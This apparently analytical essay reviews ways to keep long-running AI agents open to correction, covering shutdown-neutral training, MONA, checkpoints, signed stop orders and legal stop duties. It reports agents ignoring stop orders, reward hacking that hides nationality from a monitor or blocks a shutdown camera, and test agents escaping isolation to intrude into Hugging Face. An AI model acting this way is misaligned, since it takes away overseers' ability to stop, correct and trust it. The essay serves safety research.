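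These transcripts show that a model can care about its behaviour beyond the current episode, but not how often this happens or whether long tasks encourage it. There is direct evidence from one model line that reinforcement learning increased the grader's influence, but it is an inference that training also produces a lasting goal that would make an agent resist correction. The evidence that memory can pass goals between agents is firmer, since experimenters have seen agents continue a goal they took over from an earlier agent. The claim that an agent would resist correction to protect a goal in its notes is still a prediction from the payoff calculation.

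Training and memory could also reinforce each other. To teach an agent to write notes that will be useful tomorrow, developers have to give today's session some credit for tomorrow's results, so one training episode has to cover both sessions. If they score seven ten-hour sessions together, even a model that cares only about its score within the episode faces the expected loss of the 70-hour job, about 20 hours of work, instead of half an hour per session.

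## Ways to keep long-running agents open to correction

By default, short tasks give an agent little stake in avoiding correction. When work lasts for days, developers and operators need some other reason to expect that correction will work. They can train the agent to give no weight to how long it runs, or to look no further than its next step. They can also organise the work so that little is lost when the agent is stopped, or make it harder for the agent to resist being stopped. Each measure gives up some of what firms want from long-running agents.

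### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that break this assumption by having preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always picks A, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random.

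Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it lets them try, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now because resisting takes up the first step, but its chance of surviving rises to 90%.

| Choice | Total if the run ends after one step | Total if the run ends after two steps | Chance of a two-step run | Average total |
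|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average total resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares only runs of equal length, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns. The only advantage of resisting is a higher chance of the longer run, and the agent has no preference for longer runs. It therefore allows shutdown, even though nobody would want it to have that goal.

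Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run. He compares the agent to a customer whose flavour of free ice cream is decided by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the shop assistant to bias the wheel. A neutral agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for old age but would not buy medicine that did nothing except prolong life.

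Neutrality could replace short tasks as a reason to expect agents to let themselves be stopped. In the earlier worked example, disabling the off switch became worthwhile once the job was 71 hours long. For a neutral agent, it would not be worth even one minute of effort, however long the job.

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between short and long runs need not pick at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because real choices only change the odds of each run length. A competent agent gives some probability to every possible length whichever option it takes, so it can compare the two options length by length, as in the table.

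The proof requires that resisting have some downside for the agent. Ignoring an order can take no effort, and neutrality then gives the agent no reason to obey. Neutrality also doesn't help if resisting has a side benefit. For example, an agent that copies itself to ten servers may be harder to stop, and it may also finish more work in any given number of hours.

The proposal covers stopping but not other kinds of correction, and Thornley says he focuses on shutdown alone. If an engineer rewrites the migration agent's goal, the agent may run for as long as before, so it can still prefer to keep the old goal. For agents with persistent memory, this kind of correction threatens the most work.

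### Tests in trained agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train this property. The agent makes many attempts at the same small puzzle and earns less reward for a running length that it has already chosen often. Its reward for an attempt is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the attempt, k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1. If λ = 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in each of its first four attempts, a perfect fifth attempt earns 0.81 for the long run and 1.23 for the short one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately. It does best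 by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this method on neural networks that collected coins on small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. On 200 grids not seen in training, agents trained with two algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between short and long runs. They also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents trained in the ordinary way. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing run length at random reduced overfitting.

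The project's updated write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the probability of choosing the longer run was 99.5% for Qwen and 79% for Llama. After training, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50%, and both models nearly always chose the best option for the length they picked.

A harder test used 500 prompts unlike those in training. Each prompt included an option that made a longer run more likely but lowered the score for every possible length, as in the paperclip example. After training, the average probability of choosing that option fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which it was the models' most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

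This is encouraging evidence that the trait carries over to new situations, but a neutral agent should never give up score to influence shutdown, and these models still did so about a quarter of the time. When influencing shutdown didn't lower its score, Qwen became close to indifferent about doing it, which supports the worry about orders that an agent can ignore without losing anything. Llama learned a cruder rule and avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. The models were choosing from written lists of options. Nobody has yet reported testing the method on an agent that works for hours, although the experimenters plan to try more realistic environments.

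Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness hides a large loss because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks between them at random collects 50.5 on average and still gets the maximum score. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but point out that an agent trained to maximise total coins would learn to prefer longer runs.

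Thorstad's example has the agent choosing its running time outright, whereas Thornley expects deployed agents only to influence the odds. Long tasks raise a different but related problem. If the migration needs 70 hours and the agent's server lease ends after 60, an ordinary agent would spend ten minutes filling in a renewal form. A neutral agent would lose ten minutes of work at every possible length, so under Thornley's condition it would not renew the lease. Operators would have to do it themselves, which would annoy firms that want agents to keep themselves running. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but nobody has tested that claim experimentally.

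Neutrality also doesn't settle what happens to helper agents. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that a neutral agent would create helpers if doing so looked good enough for every length of time it might run. It argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice them.

### Judging each step on its own

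Another approach limits how far ahead training teaches an agent to look. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a project reinforces the early steps that led to it, including any that deceived the agent's supervisors. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes a method that prevents this. Each step earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's score for how useful it is likely to be to the rest of the project. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Greenblatt's suggestion of having people rate an hour of work at a time is similar.

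Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its reward rose while its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code.

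In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided the loan from the summary. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect the signal. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without knowing the applicant's nationality.

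The third setting is the closest to resisting correction. An agent on a grid earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could push both in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and finished. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the experimenters increased the number of future steps that training took into account.

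Blocking a camera now to collect a reward later is the same kind of plan as disabling an off switch now to finish a project later. MONA removes the training incentive for both, because nothing that happens after a step affects that step's reward. Training should therefore not give an agent a stronger incentive to avoid being stopped when its project is longer. But Farquhar and colleagues did not test stop orders, and they warn that the method doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. A model can still have long-term aims from another source, such as the character its developers gave it. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example with a flattering progress report that could earn more reward.

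The approval has to come from a forecast, not from results. When the experimenters scored each loan summary by how well a frozen copy of the model finished the job from it, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Forecasting is hard to do on long projects, because an overseer can probably judge whether a test is good but is much less likely to know whether a design decision on day two will help on day twenty. In the camera experiment, adding noise to the approval scores meant that training had to look further ahead for the agent to perform well, and the cheating also appeared as training looked further ahead.

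MONA gives up strategies that work but that no overseer would have endorsed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring for cheating was enough, and proposed it for much more capable ones. Models have improved greatly since then. Developers who train on outcomes will still get higher scores on work with checkable answers, so the only firm to adopt MONA would risk falling behind on benchmarks like METR's.

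### Making a stop cheap

Operators who buy a model can't change how its developer trained it, but they can control how they set up the work. Carey and Everitt give three conditions for people to keep control over whether an agent continues running. The agent must shut down when told, and it must keep its overseer informed enough to request a shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than stopping. People must also be able to stop it at any time without ending up worse off. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions leaves its user no worse off on average.

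The third condition is meant to close a loophole. An agent can obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because then no sensible person would order the shutdown. A half-finished migration can have this effect even if the agent isn't scheming. If the agent retires parts of the old database as it goes, by day three the company can't operate without the agent.

The company could instead keep the old database running until the new one has passed its tests, and have the agent save its progress after every table. Stopping the agent then loses at most one table's work, and another agent can continue from the saved state. In the earlier example, stopping the migration cost $10,000, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was at least one in 20. If saving progress cuts that cost to $500, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is at least one in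 400. The agent also has less reason to resist being stopped, provided its goal is to get the migration finished, whether or not it does the work itself.

Saving work automatically would also remove some of the reasons agents give for continuing. In one of Biyani and colleagues' trials, for example, Kimi's reason was that it had not yet submitted a repair. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents are more willing to stop when told that their work is safe.

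Making agents easy to stop without losing much work is the measure firms have the most reason to adopt anyway, since saved work also protects them against crashes. But running two databases side by side takes time and money, and restoring a saved state can't undo some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. Stopping an agent is even harder in open-ended jobs, because a company that has let an agent manage its data for two years may have nobody left who knows how to do that work.

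### Session limits, checkpoints and signed stop orders

An agent with a fixed session length stops when the session ends, even if nobody is watching, and runs again only if somebody restarts it. The limit also reduces the agent's stake in continuing, but only if its aim ends with the session. If the agent carries its plans forward in its notes, operators get the regular stops without the smaller stake. Cullen and colleagues list a related proposal, by Dalrymple, to give agents goals that expire, so that after some period they would prefer to shut down.

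Shorter sessions waste a larger share of an agent's time. If an agent needs 15 minutes at the start of each session to read its notes and check the state of the work, it loses 2.5% of a ten-hour session and 25% of a one-hour session. Firms will therefore prefer long sessions and will want the agent to carry over as much as possible from one to the next.

Checkpoints require the agent to wait for a person's approval before it continues. Unlike a stop order, a checkpoint doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. It works best when the software enforces it, for instance by withholding the login needed for deletion until somebody approves. An agent can ignore a stop message by continuing to work, but it has to break into something or mislead the approver to get past an enforced checkpoint.

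The delay that checkpoints add depends on how quickly people reply. On a 70-hour job with a checkpoint every ten hours, six half-hour waits add 3 hours. If every request waits 15 hours overnight, they add 90 hours, more than the job itself. An operator could place checkpoints by risk instead of by the clock, for example with one before the agent deletes an old database and none while it copies tables. But checkpoints give the agent a reason to write reports that will win approval, and a person who has approved twenty requests without finding a fault will probably read the next one less carefully.

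Signed stop orders let an agent check that an order comes from its operator, and they made most of the models in Biyani and colleagues' tests more likely to comply. A signature removes one reason for ignoring the order, though it doesn't change the agent's stake in continuing. It also lets developers train agents to obey real orders without training them to obey forged ones. Signing requires little beyond keeping the key safe, but someone authorized to use it has to be available whenever the agent is running, including at night.

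In the tests without signatures, 77% of the non-compliant replies neither refused nor asked for a delay, and the agents kept working. Some agents also carried on after confirming a signature, so operators shouldn't have to rely on an agent to stop itself. When a valid stop order arrives, the harness can stop calling the model and cancel its logins. The agent could then resist only by tampering with the harness, which takes work and risks discovery. This would also meet a condition of Thornley's proposal, because a neutral agent declines to resist only when resisting has a downside for it. On very long jobs an ordinary agent might still find tampering worthwhile, so combining a hard stop with neutrality would protect better than either alone.

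### Limits on autonomous operation

If competition pushes firms to drop these measures, regulators could require them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a limit on how many steps an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In its simplest form, the rule allows T consecutive steps once there is evidence that T − 1 steps carry very low risk, so good evidence about runs of 99 steps would permit runs of 100. Osogami is concerned about extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He thinks nobody can be confident that sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions are safe, so the rule would prohibit them for now.

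Existing rules often rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami finds the case for banning long-term planning agents compelling, but argues that training limits would miss agents that gain much of their ability from reasoning while they work. Limiting that later computation would not work well either, because many copies can reason in parallel, and one run can store results for the next. An agent's actions are easier to count than its reasoning, and counting them doesn't require anyone to observe the outside world.

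The limit would keep people involved in long work, but it is only loosely connected to an agent's stake, because neither the number of steps an agent takes nor its running time shows how far ahead it plans. Persistent memory creates the same problem for this rule that Osogami finds with limits on computation. If a person restarts an agent every 100 steps and the agent resumes its old plan from its notes, it is unclear whether the count should start again. A regulator would also have to decide whether clicking "approve" counts as human involvement.

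Gathering the evidence would also take a lot of running time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in a serious incident, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without one. If each run lasts a day, that is 82 years of running time for a single increase in the limit. Testers could run the agents in parallel, but agents that recognise a test might behave better than they would in ordinary use. Firms would lose much of what they want from overnight and multi-day agents, and they would have a strong incentive to define "step" broadly.

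### Legal duties to stop

Current law has few rules on stopping AI systems. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", which is close to Carey and Everitt's condition that stopping should do no harm. But it doesn't define a safe state for a half-copied database, for example.

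Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and the technical means in cases involving agents. On this evidence, a law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would do little about agents.

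Having a way to stop an agent is not enough either. In February 2026, people walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Recognising a trapped person takes no expertise, but an engineer reading an agent's log at night has a much harder job. A rule that requires a stop button therefore also needs to specify who watches the agent and what evidence is enough to stop it.

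An incident in July 2026 shows how this can go wrong when agents spread across several organisations. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and around 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

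Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. For the migration agent, these might include the model's developer, the cloud provider and the company that owns the databases. He would also give authorities emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure level, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to judge when a stop is justified. He expects some stops to fail, so he also wants fallbacks that work without AI. These would protect against agents that have become indispensable, but firms would have to keep paying for people and systems that the agents were meant to replace.

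A blunt government order to stop an AI system can be expensive for the company that runs it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Perez notes that existing rules barely cover staged returns like this one. Clear conditions for restarting would make a stop less costly to the firm, so it would have less reason to fight one.
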